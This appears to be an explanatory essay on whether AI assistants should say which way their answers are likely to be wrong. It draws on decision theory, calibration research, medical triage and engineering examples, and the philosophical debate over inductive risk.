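# Should AI assistants report which way they are likely to be wrong?

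## What it means to say which way an answer is likely to be wrong

An error-direction report accompanies an answer and states which way the answer may be wrong, the consequences of each possible mistake, or both. Some professions already expect one. Medical researchers who follow the guideline *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* have to "discuss both direction and magnitude of any potential bias" in their own results. AI assistants may say how confident they are, but they seldom report the direction or consequences of their possible mistakes.

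Suppose a woman who has had stomach pain since lunch asks an assistant late in the evening whether she should go to hospital, and it replies, "I am 85% confident this is not an emergency." The assistant therefore puts the chance of an emergency at 15%, or about one in seven. Its answer can be wrong in only one direction, by missing an emergency. But she can't tell from the reply whether the 15% consists of conditions that can wait until morning or conditions that can't wait an hour. She also can't tell how many past users who got the same 85% turned out to have an emergency, which might be 15 in 100 or 30. And the reply doesn't compare a wasted evening in a waiting room with a night at home with something that needed a surgeon. That comparison determines how small a chance of an emergency is still worth acting on (decision theorists call this cut-off an action threshold).

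*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) splits a recommendation about emergency care into the probability that the patient needs it and a value judgment about how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to send someone in unnecessarily. Medical knowledge alone can't settle that value judgment, so two clinicians can agree on the probability and still give the patient opposite advice. A model's recommendation to stay at home also implicitly reflects some weighting of the two errors, whether or not anyone chose it.

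### Uncertainty, track record and stakes

A fuller reply could describe the uncertainty in her case, the assistant's record on cases like hers, or the stakes. People easily confuse these, though the evidence for each comes from a different source.

Uncertainty about a single case is lopsided, or skewed, when it extends further on one side of the estimate than on the other. A cancer patient predicted to live six months can die at most six months early but may live for several years, as *Disarming the guarded prognosis* (Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues, 2005) points out. Household spending is also skewed upward, according to *Understanding and Neutralizing the Expense Prediction Bias* (Howard, Hardisty and colleagues, 2022), because a car repair can add far more to a month's bills than a quiet month takes off. Of the 245 large dams in *Big is Fragile* (2016), one in ten exceeded its estimated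 cost by more than twice the estimate, whereas a dam can come in under by no more than the estimate itself.

The 102 patients whom Stockler and colleagues followed died at a roughly exponential rate, so in each period as long as the median survival, about half of those still alive at its start died. If the median is *m* months, the share still alive after *t* months is 2^(−*t*/*m*), which is 90% at about 0.15*m* and 10% at about 3.3*m*. For a patient whose estimated median survival is 12 months, the middle 80% of outcomes runs from just under 2 months to about 40, or from about 10 months below the estimate to about 28 months above it.

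A bias is a tendency to err in one direction over many cases. Finding one requires a record of past cases, because examining a single case more closely won't reveal it. Stockler and colleagues cite an earlier study of 468 hospice patients in which doctors' survival predictions were too optimistic 63% of the time and too pessimistic 17%. *Consumers underestimate future annual spending by over $5,000* (2022) reports a bias in people's predictions of their own spending. *Guidelines for Expressing the Uncertainty of Measurement Results Containing Uncorrected Bias* (Phillips, Eberhardt and Parry, 1997) describes a manufacturer whose position indicators all read about 0.5% too high, with very little variation among them.

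The stakes can also be unequal, even when an answer is equally likely to be wrong in either direction. Yamin and colleagues note that clinical protocols for stroke and sepsis deliberately tolerate false alarms so that doctors miss fewer real cases. A household that budgets too much for the month has money left over, while one that budgets too little may turn to a payday loan, at more than 250% interest in some US states, according to The Conversation's *We tend to underestimate our future expenses*. After a tunnel ceiling in Boston fell on a car in 2006 and killed a passenger, an official on the investigating board attributed the collapse to "about $1.50 per anchor", as The New York Times reported in *Collapse of Big Dig Ceiling in Boston Is Tied to Glue* (2007). The usual tests of language models ignore these differences. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) complain in *UtilityBench* that such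 tests penalise a wrong answer to a practice algebra problem as much as a wrong medication dose.

An adviser who knows that an answer is biased in one direction should usually correct the answer rather than report the bias. Phillips and colleagues, who worked at the US standards institute NIST and at Boeing, strongly recommend correcting a bias wherever that is practical. Their paper is about cases where it isn't, such as an automated instrument whose software the user can't alter. In those cases they would state the bias with its plus or minus sign and let the margin of error become uneven. In one of their examples, a machine measures 4 micrometres short. After correction, its margin would be 10.6 micrometres either way. Without correction, the true length may lie up to 14.6 micrometres above the reading but only 6.6 below. A company that has found a bias in its AI model's advice but has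 not yet managed to train it out seems to be in much the same position.

The reply fails when uncertainty is lopsided, as the dams show. Their median cost overrun was 27%, but the average was 96%. If a planner who learned of the bias raised every estimate by 27%, half the dams would cost more than the new estimate and half would cost less, which removes the bias in the sense of erring more often one way than the other. Costs would still average about 54% above the new estimates (1.96 divided by 1.27), because the overruns are much larger than the savings. Whoever pays for the dams would still need to know that large overruns are more likely than equally large savings.

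Uncertainty can also be lopsided without bias. In a study by Stockler and colleagues, cancer specialists were too optimistic for 35% of patients and too pessimistic for 39%, a negligible difference, even though survival itself was strongly skewed. A bias found in one setting may also not hold in another, so a warning that "doctors overestimate survival" could help some groups of patients and mislead others. In *Physicians' clinical prediction of survival in head and neck cancer patients* (2020), 59% of predictions were too optimistic, but in *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer* (2022), 43.5% were too low and only 23% too high.

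### The anchor bolt

A builder asks how much load each of two bolts in a concrete ceiling can hold before it pulls out. The best estimate for each bolt is 10 kilonewtons (kN), about the weight of one tonne. Each estimate has an 80% prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true value with 80% probability, leaving a 10% chance that the value is below the range and a 10% chance that it is above. Both intervals are 5 kN wide.

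| | 10% chance that the strength is below | Equal chance of above or below | 10% chance that the strength is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bolt | 6 kN | 10 kN | 11 kN |
| Second bolt | 9 kN | 10 kN | 14 kN |

The entries in the table are quantiles: values that the true quantity falls below with a stated probability. The first bolt's 0.1 quantile, or 10th percentile, is 6 kN. The middle column holds the 0.5 quantile, better known as the median. (Survival researchers often count from the other end. In *Estimating scenarios for survival time in patients with advanced melanoma* (2024), the 90th percentile is the time at which 90% of patients are still alive, so it marks the short survival times.)

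If the builder hangs an 8 kN load, the second bolt has less than a 10% chance of being too weak, because 8 kN is below its 10th percentile. For the first bolt, the chance is between 10% and 50%, or 30% if the probability is spread evenly between 6 and 10 kN. An assistant that answered "10 kN, moderately confident" would have given the same answer for both bolts, so the builder couldn't tell which was safer.

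The median is 10 kN in both cases, so each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. The estimates differ in how far the true strength could fall below 10 kN, which is the dangerous direction. Structural engineers write their rules to guard against that shortfall. CEN's *Eurocode 2* (2018), the European standard for fastenings in concrete, defines a fastener's characteristic resistance as the strength that it has a 95% probability of exceeding. By that definition, the first bolt's characteristic resistance is below 6 kN, even though its median strength is 10 kN.

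A direction alone would not have been enough for the builder either. The European Food Safety Authority's advisers list plus and minus signs among the ways to express uncertainty, but *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) repeats the authority's recommendation not to use them without a quantitative definition, because their meaning is ambiguous. The builder could use a statement such as "one chance in ten that it is below 6 kN", whereas "could be weaker than stated" is true of both bolts.

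The ceiling in Boston hung from anchors set in epoxy, and there the problem was a bias. The US National Transportation Safety Board traced the collapse to an epoxy that could not sustain a long-term load. According to Claims Journal's *Fatal Big Dig Ceiling Failure Blamed on 'Epoxy Creep'* (2007), the epoxy had acceptable strength in the short term but gave way under much lower loads over longer periods. The board tested a standard version, which held, and a fast-setting version, every sample of which failed within 80 days. Anyone who judged the fast-setting epoxy by a short test would therefore have overestimated how much load it could hold over time, and an engineer who understood creep could have said so in advance. The supplier did note that the fast-setting version was not for long-term use, but The New York Times reported that the note was in the fine print and no one took in what it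 meant.

### When the numbers deserve trust

All of this assumes that the stated probabilities mean something. They are calibrated if they match how often the events happen, so that when an adviser says 85%, the event occurs about 85% of the time. Stockler and colleagues checked this for survival by asking the specialists how long the worst-off 10% of similar patients, the middle patient and the best-off 10% would live. As expected, 10% of patients died before the first figure and half lived at least as long as the second. But 17% outlived the third, when only 10% should have. The specialists' 80% intervals therefore contained the truth 73% of the time, and the shortfall was all at the upper end. From that total alone, a reader would learn that the doctors were slightly overconfident, but not that they had underestimated how long the longest-surviving patients would live.

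*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a language model that runs on users' own devices, found that the model's stated confidence averaged about 99%. If a person were given one right and one wrong answer to factual questions and picked the one with the higher stated confidence, they would be right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Such confidence figures carry almost no information about whether an answer is wrong or in which direction.

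A wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is either a false positive (a yes that should have been a no) or a false negative (a no that should have been a yes). In *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* (2022), which covered 1,833 palliative-care patients, doctors who predicted death within a week were right 77% of the time, but doctors foresaw only 37% of the deaths that came within a week. For every 100 such deaths, there were 63 false negatives and about 11 false positives. A family that heard only the 77% figure would probably worry more about a false positive, although false negatives were far more common.

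### What the evidence has to settle

Whether AI assistants should report which way they are likely to be wrong depends first on whether the report would change a good decision. We can use decision theory to calculate when it would, but only if the adviser's probabilities are sound. The calculation doesn't settle whether the assistant or the person who will live with the mistakes should judge how bad each mistake would be. That question requires philosophical argument.

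The next question is whether an adviser can know which way it is likely to be wrong. The records of forecasters and engineers show whether trained people can, and experiments in which people judge their own estimates show whether untrained people can. Researchers stress-test AI models by giving them prepared cases with agreed answers and counting the errors on each side. In some of these tests, health chatbots under-triaged, meaning they advised less urgent care than the patient needed. Researchers can learn from such counts which way a model leans, but not whether the model could have reported the lean itself. To test that, they have to ask models directly for ranges and for how serious their mistakes would be, then compare the replies with outcomes and with the models' own choices.

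As the fine print in Boston suggests, whether a lopsided range or a warning about consequences helps readers make better decisions is a separate question. Only experiments on people can answer it.

A single outcome is little help in checking such a report. A bolt that pulls out at 8 kN, for example, is compatible with both estimates in the table. Checking a stated range takes many cases and a scoring rule that rewards honest reporting of quantiles. It is even harder to check a model's statement of how much worse one mistake would be than the other for a particular user, because no later event reveals this. An examiner can still test whether the model's recommendations are consistent with that statement.

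## Decision theory: when the direction of error changes the best choice

The woman with stomach pain can make two mistakes. She can go to hospital when she has no emergency (a false positive) or stay at home when she has one (a false negative). Suppose she thinks a missed emergency would be ten times as bad as a wasted evening in the waiting room. Her cost ratio, the harm of a false negative divided by the harm of a false positive, is 10.

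If 100 women in her position, each with a 15% chance of an emergency, all go to hospital, about 85 of them waste an evening, for a total loss of 85. If they all stay at home, about 15 miss an emergency, for a total loss of 150. The expected loss (the average over many such cases) is therefore 0.85 for going and 1.5 for staying, so she should go, although she probably has nothing serious. If she thought the two mistakes equally bad, then with the same 15% chance of an emergency, the expected loss would still be 0.85 for going but only 0.15 for staying, so she should stay at home.

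### The action threshold

The same calculation works for any probability *p*. Someone who acts pays for a false positive with probability 1 − *p*, and someone who doesn't act pays for a false negative with probability *p*. The expected costs are equal when (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false positive) = *p* × (cost of a false negative). Solving for *p* gives the action threshold:

*action threshold = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)*

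Acting has the lower expected loss when the probability is above the threshold. The threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, if wrongly failing to act is 10 times as bad as acting needlessly, and 50% if the two errors are equally bad. The woman's 15% falls between the two, so the advice she should get depends on how much worse the first error would be for her.

Each cost in the formula is how much worse the wrong choice is than the right one. If she has appendicitis, she will need an operation whether she goes tonight or tomorrow, so the cost of staying at home is only the harm from the delay. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer set the rule out this way in 1975, for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient when the diagnosis is uncertain and no further test is available. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the derivation. The net benefit *B* is how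 much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without it, and the net harm *H* is how much worse off a healthy patient is with treatment than without it. The threshold is 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), which is the formula above with *B* as the cost of a false negative and *H* as the cost of a false positive.

There is often an option between staying at home and going to hospital, such as phoning a nurse. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for this kind of choice. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower one, should treat without testing above the upper one, and should test and follow the result in between. Suppose a call to a nurse is a tenth as bad as a wasted evening, and the nurse sends in 90% of callers who have an emergency and 20% of those who don't. With a cost ratio of 10, calling is the best option when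 the chance of an emergency is between about 3% and 39%. At 15%, calling has an expected cost of 0.42, about half that of going straight to hospital. With a cost ratio of 1, calling is best only between about 27% and 78%, so at 15% the woman should stay at home without calling. The extra option lowers the expected cost for some people, but the best choice still depends on how they weigh the two mistakes.

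The formula can also be used to infer how someone weighs the two errors from the risk at which they would act. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. Since 80% divided by 20% is 4, he is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, even if he has never thought about the ratio.

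An adviser who uses the rule has to specify which event the probability refers to. Djulbegovic and colleagues discuss patients who have had a blood clot and could take anticoagulants to prevent another. Here the "disease" is the outcome the treatment is meant to prevent, and a doctor who enters it as both a probability and a harm counts it twice. They propose treating the predisposition to clots as certain and comparing the patient's untreated risk with a different threshold, the harm of the drug divided by the share of clots it prevents. If a drug caused serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevented 80% of clots, a patient who considered a bleed as bad as a clot should take it when the untreated risk of another clot exceeded 2.5%. The threshold would be 5% for a patient who considered a bleed twice as bad as a clot.

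### The best estimate of a quantity

Many questions call for a number rather than a yes or no. Suppose a small company must decide how much cash to set aside for a repair before it knows the bill. Every dollar it is short will cost 4 cents in borrowing and late fees, and every dollar left over will cost 1 cent in lost interest.

The company can settle this one dollar at a time. An extra dollar saves 4 cents if the bill turns out to be higher than the reserve and wastes 1 cent if it doesn't. Let *F*(*q*) be the probability that the bill is no higher than a reserve of *q* dollars. The next dollar is worth adding as long as 4 × (1 − *F*(*q*)) is greater than 1 × *F*(*q*), and the company should stop when they are equal. In general:

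*F(q) = shortfall cost / (shortfall cost + surplus cost)*

With costs of 4 and 1, *F*(*q*) is 0.8, so the company should hold the 80th percentile of the possible bills. It would hold the median only if the two costs were equal. This is the same action threshold as before, because each extra dollar is a yes-or-no decision. Holding that dollar is worthwhile when the chance of needing it is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

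Suppose the bill follows a lognormal distribution with a median of $100,000 and a sigma of 0.5. The logarithm of the amount then follows a bell curve, so the bill is as likely to be more than double the median as less than half of it. About two-thirds of bills would fall between $61,000 and $165,000, and the 80th percentile is $152,000. A reserve of $100,000 would cost the company about $1,280 on average in fees and lost interest, while a reserve of $152,000 would cost about $940. A company with the same possible bills but the opposite costs, 1 cent per dollar of shortfall and 4 cents per dollar of surplus, should hold the 20th percentile, $66,000.

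Statisticians call a cost that differs between the two directions asymmetric loss. The economist Clive Granger wrote about it in 1969 in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (reprinted 2001). Forecasting theory at the time usually assumed that the cost of an error grew with its square, whichever direction it went in. Granger thought this unrealistic for economics and management, and suggested adding a constant to the forecast as a useful though imperfect way to allow for unequal costs. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, give the quantile formula above for costs that rise in a straight line on each side. (Statisticians also score stated quantiles with these costs, under the name pinball loss.)

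Christoffersen and Diebold's main point is that the best forecast under unequal costs is deliberately biased, and that the right amount of bias changes with the uncertainty. Suppose the company's ordinary monthly cash needs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $50,000. With costs of 4 and 1, the best reserve is about $42,000 above the average need. In a quiet month, with a standard deviation of $5,000, the best margin is about $4,200. Keeping the usual $42,000 margin that month would lose the company about $420, compared with $100 with no margin and $70 with the best one. Under a different cost function they study, in which losses grow exponentially on one side, doubling the standard deviation quadruples the margin.

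If an adviser builds a margin into an estimate without mentioning it, a company that receives the figure $152,000 can't tell whether it is a typical bill or a cautious one, and may add its own margin on top. Someone who later checks the adviser's record will find that most bills were lower than estimated, but won't know whether the adviser was cautious or mistaken.

### When a sound probability is enough

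A sceptic could accept all of this and still see no need for error-direction reports. If an assistant gives the woman a sound probability, she can compare it with her own threshold. If it gives the company the full distribution of possible bills, the company can choose the percentile that suits its costs. The assistant never has to say which mistake is worse, so it can't impose its own view on them.

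This is a strong objection, supported by theorems. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the theorem for probabilities with a rain forecast. If it rains on 20% of the days with a 20% forecast and on 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, a person who carries an umbrella only on the 80% days, and minds getting wet as much as carrying it needlessly, can't do better by changing what they do at either forecast. In economists' terms, this person has no swap regret. Predictions are calibrated if and only if nobody who relies on them alone has swap regret, however much they mind each mistake.

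Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998) proved in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management* that if a forecast of a quantity gives the correct probability for every possible value, no user can expect to do better with another forecast, however they weigh different errors. Their working paper, *Evaluating Density Forecasts* (1997), limits this result to comparisons with forecasts that use the same information or less.

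For a yes-or-no question, the objection holds when the user knows how many times worse one mistake is than the other and receives a probability of the event she cares about that is calibrated for cases like hers. For a quantity, she needs to know how bad an error in each direction would be and to receive the whole distribution, or at least the quantile that is best given those consequences. Under those conditions, a warning that one mistake is worse than the other adds nothing. But a distribution already shows how far the true value may lie on each side of the estimate, so it is itself a report on the direction of error. For quantities, then, the objection is an argument against lecturing people about consequences, and it supports giving them lopsided ranges.

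A probability also needs to be calibrated for cases like the user's, not just on average. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) notes that a calibrated prediction can fall well short of the best possible one, and *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives the example of a disease predictor that is calibrated across all patients but not for the few with a certain medical history. Suppose an assistant tells everyone with stomach pain that the chance of an emergency is 15%, which is right on average. One in ten of them has recently had abdominal surgery and has a 42% chance, while the rest have a 12% chance. A user with a cost ratio of 10 loses nothing by relying on the average, because she should go to hospital at 12%, 15% or 42%. A user with a cost ratio of 4 has a threshold of 20%, so at 15% she stays at home, which is a bad choice if she has had the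 surgery. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) proves that perfectly calibrated predictions can be more useful to some decision makers than to others.

If the assistant knows about the surgery, it should simply give 42%. If it doesn't know, it could say that the figure is too low for anyone who has had a recent operation. The user can act on that statement because she knows whether she has had one.

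### Users who have not worked out the costs

Few people come to a decision knowing how much worse one kind of error would be than the other, and specialists can struggle to agree on this. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, the threshold for treatment depends on how ill the patient is and how much weight individual doctors and patients give to each risk. Researchers have tried several times to determine this threshold but still have no agreed method.

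Choosing what to do requires knowing the costs of each kind of error as well as the probability. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) consider a student who might drop out of a course. If unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, the college should step in when the chance of a dropout is above 9%. Without the cost of unnecessary support, a model can't calculate this threshold, so they count it as correct if it gives the probability, names the missing cost and declines to choose.

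That is probably stricter than ordinary advice needs to be, since a rough idea of how bad each error would be is often enough. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) reverses Pauker and Kassirer's rule for doctors who find it hard to put numbers on those harms. It starts from the probability of disease, *p*, and calculates the ratio of harms at which the choice would change, (1 − *p*)/*p*, rather than calculating a threshold probability from a given ratio. At a 20% chance of disease, treatment is worthwhile only if failing to treat a sick patient is at least four times as bad as treating a healthy one.

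Nixon and colleagues apply this to a healthy 40-year-old woman whose urine test shows bacteria but who has no symptoms of an infection. She has about a 6% chance of developing symptoms, so treatment is the better choice only if leaving her untreated would be at least about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. They consider her health, antibiotic resistance and money in turn. They judge that her health might suffer more from under-treatment than from over-treatment, but not 16 times more, and that antibiotic resistance and money both favour waiting. They only need to judge that the ratio is below 16, so they don't have to estimate it exactly.

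For the woman with stomach pain, the break-even ratio is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. An assistant could make an error-direction report that leaves the weighing to her: "Going tonight makes sense if missing an emergency would be at least six times as bad for you as a wasted evening." Many people could judge that at once, particularly if the assistant also explained what a night's delay might do.

Doctors may already skip this step by adding some caution to the probability itself. In an earlier survey, 553 medical practitioners greatly overestimated the chance of disease in several written cases. Nixon and colleagues suggest that some of them were reporting how inclined they were to act. If so, the answers imply cost ratios of 15.8 for pneumonia, 16.7 for breast cancer and 21.4 for coronary artery disease. The pneumonia figure is close to the 14.7 that Nixon and colleagues derive from older research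 on doctors' attitudes to risk. This match gives their suggestion some support, but the calculation assumes that the doctors privately knew the true probabilities, and the survey results give reason to doubt that.

Whatever the doctors were doing, it would be dangerous for an assistant to inflate probabilities to allow for the stakes. If it inflated the odds of an emergency tenfold, and a user then treated a missed emergency as 10 times as bad as a needless hospital visit, she would in effect be treating it as 100 times as bad. She would go to hospital whenever the true chance of an emergency was above about 1%.

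### Users who receive only one number

The sceptic's argument also fails when the adviser gives only a single figure for a quantity. A company told "about $100,000" cannot work out the 80th percentile from that figure, however well it knows its own costs, just as the builder couldn't tell the two anchor bolts apart. Granger (1999), in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*, concluded that a forecast of the average is best only in a very limited class of situations, and that forecasters generally need to provide the whole distribution.

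A full distribution is a lot to put in a chat reply, and the median and the 80th percentile would be enough for a company with costs of 4 and 1. An assistant that doesn't know the user's costs could give a few quantiles on each side of the median.

### Users with a biased adviser

Bairaktari and colleagues acknowledge that perfect calibration is an ideal no one really achieves. Suppose a model puts the chance of an emergency at 8%, but 14% of the patients who receive that figure turn out to have one. A patient who considers a missed emergency 10 times as bad as an unnecessary visit should go in if the chance is above about 9%, so she stays at home. If an unnecessary visit counts as 1 unit of harm, 100 such patients suffer 140 units by staying at home, compared with 86 if they had all gone in. Each patient knew how bad either mistake would be for her and reasoned correctly from the figure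 she had.

The bias changes the best choice only for patients whose threshold lies between 8% and 14%, which means a cost ratio between about 6 and 11.5. A patient with a cost ratio of 5 has a threshold of about 17%, so she should stay at home whether her risk is 8% or 14%. A patient with a cost ratio of 20 has a threshold just under 5%, so she should go at either figure. For patients outside the affected range, a warning that the model's figure is too low would be true but would not change the best choice.

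Suppose another model gives the same patients 20%, which is also six percentage points from the truth, but too high instead of too low. The patient with a cost ratio of 10 would be better off with this model, because she would correctly go to hospital. The patient with a cost ratio of 5 would be better off with the model that gives 8%, because 20% would send her to hospital when she should stay at home. Diebold and colleagues proved that no ranking of two incorrect forecasts is right for every user. To choose between two imperfect models, a user therefore needs to know which way each one errs as well as the average size of its errors.

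Someone who holds the model's record can often correct the error without involving the patient, by replacing the 8% with 14% or by changing the cut-off. In their triage study, Yamin and colleagues found that most models ranked patients well by risk but gave poorly calibrated probabilities. They propose that a hospital choose its cut-off for each model from a sample of cases that its own clinicians have reviewed. From such a sample, a hospital with a cost ratio of 10 would learn that it should send in patients to whom this model gives 8%. The method works as long as the model's ranking stays informative and its figures keep the same relationship to outcomes. A person who consults a chatbot at home has no reviewed cases, so she will take the 8% at face value unless the company that runs the chatbot corrects the figure or discloses the bias.

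### Why not just raise the estimate?

If an adviser says that an estimate is probably too low, the listener may reasonably ask why the adviser didn't raise it. An adviser who thinks a probability is too low should raise it wherever possible, just as they should correct any known bias. The question is harder for a quantity, because "too low" can mean either that the estimate is too low more often than too high or that its largest errors are underestimates.

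If uncertainty is symmetrical and has a single peak, the mode, median and mean are equal, and there is nothing to report about direction. For the repair bill, the mode, or most likely value, is $78,000, the median is $100,000 and the mean is $113,000. Any of these could be called the best estimate. The mode is best if only a near-exact answer is useful, the median if the loss is proportional to the size of the error, and the mean if the loss grows with the square of the error.

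| Estimate | Chance that the bill is higher | Average excess when it is higher | Average saving when it is lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode, $78,000 | 69% | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Median, $100,000 | 50% | $57,000 | $30,000 |
| Mean, $113,000 | 40% | $56,000 | $37,000 |
| 80th percentile, $152,000 | 20% | $55,000 | $63,000 |

An adviser who estimates $78,000 can truthfully add that the bill will probably be higher. Here the critic is right that the adviser could raise the estimate. At $100,000, the bill is as likely to be lower as higher, but the average excess is almost twice the average saving. Raising the estimate to $113,000, the mean, makes the excesses and savings cancel out over many repairs, but the bill is then below the estimate 60% of the time. It is more than $75,000 above the estimate about 10% of the time, and more than $75,000 below it less than 3% of the time. An adviser who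 gives the mean could therefore say that the estimate is probably too high but that, if it is badly wrong, it is probably too low.

Raising the estimate changes the point from which the company measures its errors, but not the possible bills. An estimate of $152,000 would suit the company that pays 4 cents for each dollar of shortfall, but would be far too high for the company with the opposite costs, which should hold $66,000. An adviser who doesn't know which company is asking could tell either of them that the bill is as likely to be above $100,000 as below it, with a one-in-five chance each of being above $152,000 or below $66,000.

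## The argument over who should weigh the consequences

An adviser who gives a company the whole range of possible repair bills lets the company decide how much a shortfall matters. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether advisers can always leave that kind of decision to the people they advise. They were mostly writing about scientists, and they call the problem inductive risk, meaning the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence.

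### Can an adviser just report the probability?

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists have to make ethical judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question. Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. We would want much better evidence that the drug was safe. He also wondered what probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before they set off the first atomic bomb, and whether they had ever framed the question that way.

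Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted this reasoning but concluded that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no live virus. The laboratory can't tell from the statement "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" whether a doctor will give the vaccine to children or a vet will give it to pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for monkeys but not for children, so a single verdict would be wrong for one of the two uses. If the laboratory always applied the children's standard, the vet would have to do without a vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. Jeffrey thought the scientist could either give everyone the same probability and let them decide, or make a separate decision for each use.

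An AI assistant can ask who the vaccine is for and make a separate decision in each case, which a textbook writer cannot do because they will never meet most of their readers.

Rudner had anticipated the suggestion that scientists should report only probabilities. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 15% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 15%, which raises the same problem. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he considered Rudner's point one of the most serious difficulties for his own view and conceded that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

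Rudner's point applies to AI models because someone has to decide how long they should reason. A model that puts the chance of an emergency at 15% might have reached 12% or 20% if it had reasoned for longer. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company shortened two of the thinking-time settings for its GPT-5.2 Thinking model in January 2026 because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. Less thinking time may be acceptable for a question about a recipe but not for one about appendicitis, so whoever sets the default has made a judgment about stakes, even if the model reports only a probability. This is a much smaller judgment than deciding for the woman with stomach pain whether she should go to hospital, because a few percentage points matter only to people whose threshold for acting is close to the model's estimate.

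### Can an adviser hedge its way to neutrality?

The philosopher Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in 2000, using research on whether dioxins cause cancer. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) sets out her case before disputing it. Regulators will shut down some useful industry if scientists conclude that dioxins are highly carcinogenic, but the public may stay exposed to a poison if scientists conclude that they aren't. To reach either conclusion, the scientists have to choose a level of statistical significance, interpret ambiguous data, and decide whether to assume that there is a safe dose. Someone who receives only the final probability can't see any of those choices.

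Betz distinguishes Rudner's claim that scientists can't avoid value judgments from Douglas's claim that it would be wrong for them to try. He finds a gap in Rudner's version, because a scientist who settled every open choice by rolling a die wouldn't obviously be following any particular values. Douglas's version avoids this gap because it requires only that the choices can harm other people, which gives the scientist a duty to consider that harm.

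An AI model may be in the position of the scientist with the die. Perhaps nobody at the company decided how the model should weigh a missed emergency against a wasted evening, and the model may not weigh them consistently. Patients will still suffer the results. If Douglas is right, the company has a duty to find out what those results are, and can't excuse itself by saying it never chose them.

Betz answers that scientists don't have to say yes or no. They can give ranges, run several models side by side, say that an outcome is possible, or make their advice conditional on stated values. He argues that they can always weaken a claim until it is as secure as "coal burns". His example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose guidance to authors distinguishes six levels of understanding. At the lowest level, authors might report only that a process is poorly understood.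 At the next, they know whether a quantity is positive or negative but not how large it is. At the highest, they can give a full probability distribution.

Douglas had already objected to this kind of defence. She argued that scientists must still decide whether their statement of uncertainty is accurate enough, and that "the judgment that some uncertainty is not important is always a moral judgment." Betz agrees that some hedged statements carry a real risk of error but denies that all do. A full admission of ignorance, for instance, is well supported by the evidence.

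He is probably right about that, but the most secure statements are also the least useful. "It is possible that this is an emergency" is beyond reasonable doubt, and the woman knew it before she asked. A more useful answer carries some risk of being wrong, and how much risk the assistant should take depends on what she could lose from a mistaken answer or an empty one. Betz mentions the related complaint that advisers who hedge too carefully will be ignored. He notes that its proponents offer no detailed evidence, but thinks it deserves investigation.

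The format of an answer can also force a value judgment. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* broadens Rudner's assumption about how scientists must communicate their results, and concludes that science advisers have to make value judgments for practical reasons. Suppose a health app can display only "stay at home", "see a doctor tomorrow" or "go now". The model or the app's designer then has to decide which one to show for a 15% risk.

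Advisers also influence which options people consider. A talk at the AAP 2026 Conference, a philosophy meeting in Brisbane, pointed out that scientists help select the actions and outcomes policymakers compare, and help put numbers on how good or bad those outcomes are. An assistant that discusses going to hospital and staying in bed, but never mentions a nurse's phone line, has narrowed the woman's choice before giving her any probability.

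So an adviser probably can't be perfectly neutral, but it can make many of its value judgments visible. The two sides are closer on this than their dispute suggests. Betz observes that Douglas herself favours advice conditional on stated values. An adviser gives that kind of advice when it tells the woman the break-even ratio and leaves the weighing to her.

### Three policies for an assistant

An assistant could state only probabilities. It could also state the consequences of a mistake in either direction and let the user weigh them. Or it could silently shade its answer towards whatever it considers safe. The table applies each policy to the woman with stomach pain and to the company that must set aside cash for a repair.

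| Policy | Stomach pain | Repair bill |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities only | "The chance of an emergency is about 15%." | "The bill is as likely to be above $100,000 as below it. There is a one-in-five chance that it is above $152,000, and the same chance that it is below $66,000." |
| Probabilities and both consequences | "The chance is about 15%. If it is an emergency, waiting until morning could make an operation riskier. If it isn't, you lose an evening. Going makes sense if the delay would be at least six times as bad for you." | The same figures, then: "If a dollar short costs you four times as much as a dollar left over, set aside $152,000. If they cost the same, set aside $100,000." |
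| Silent shading | "You should go to hospital." | "Set aside $152,000." |

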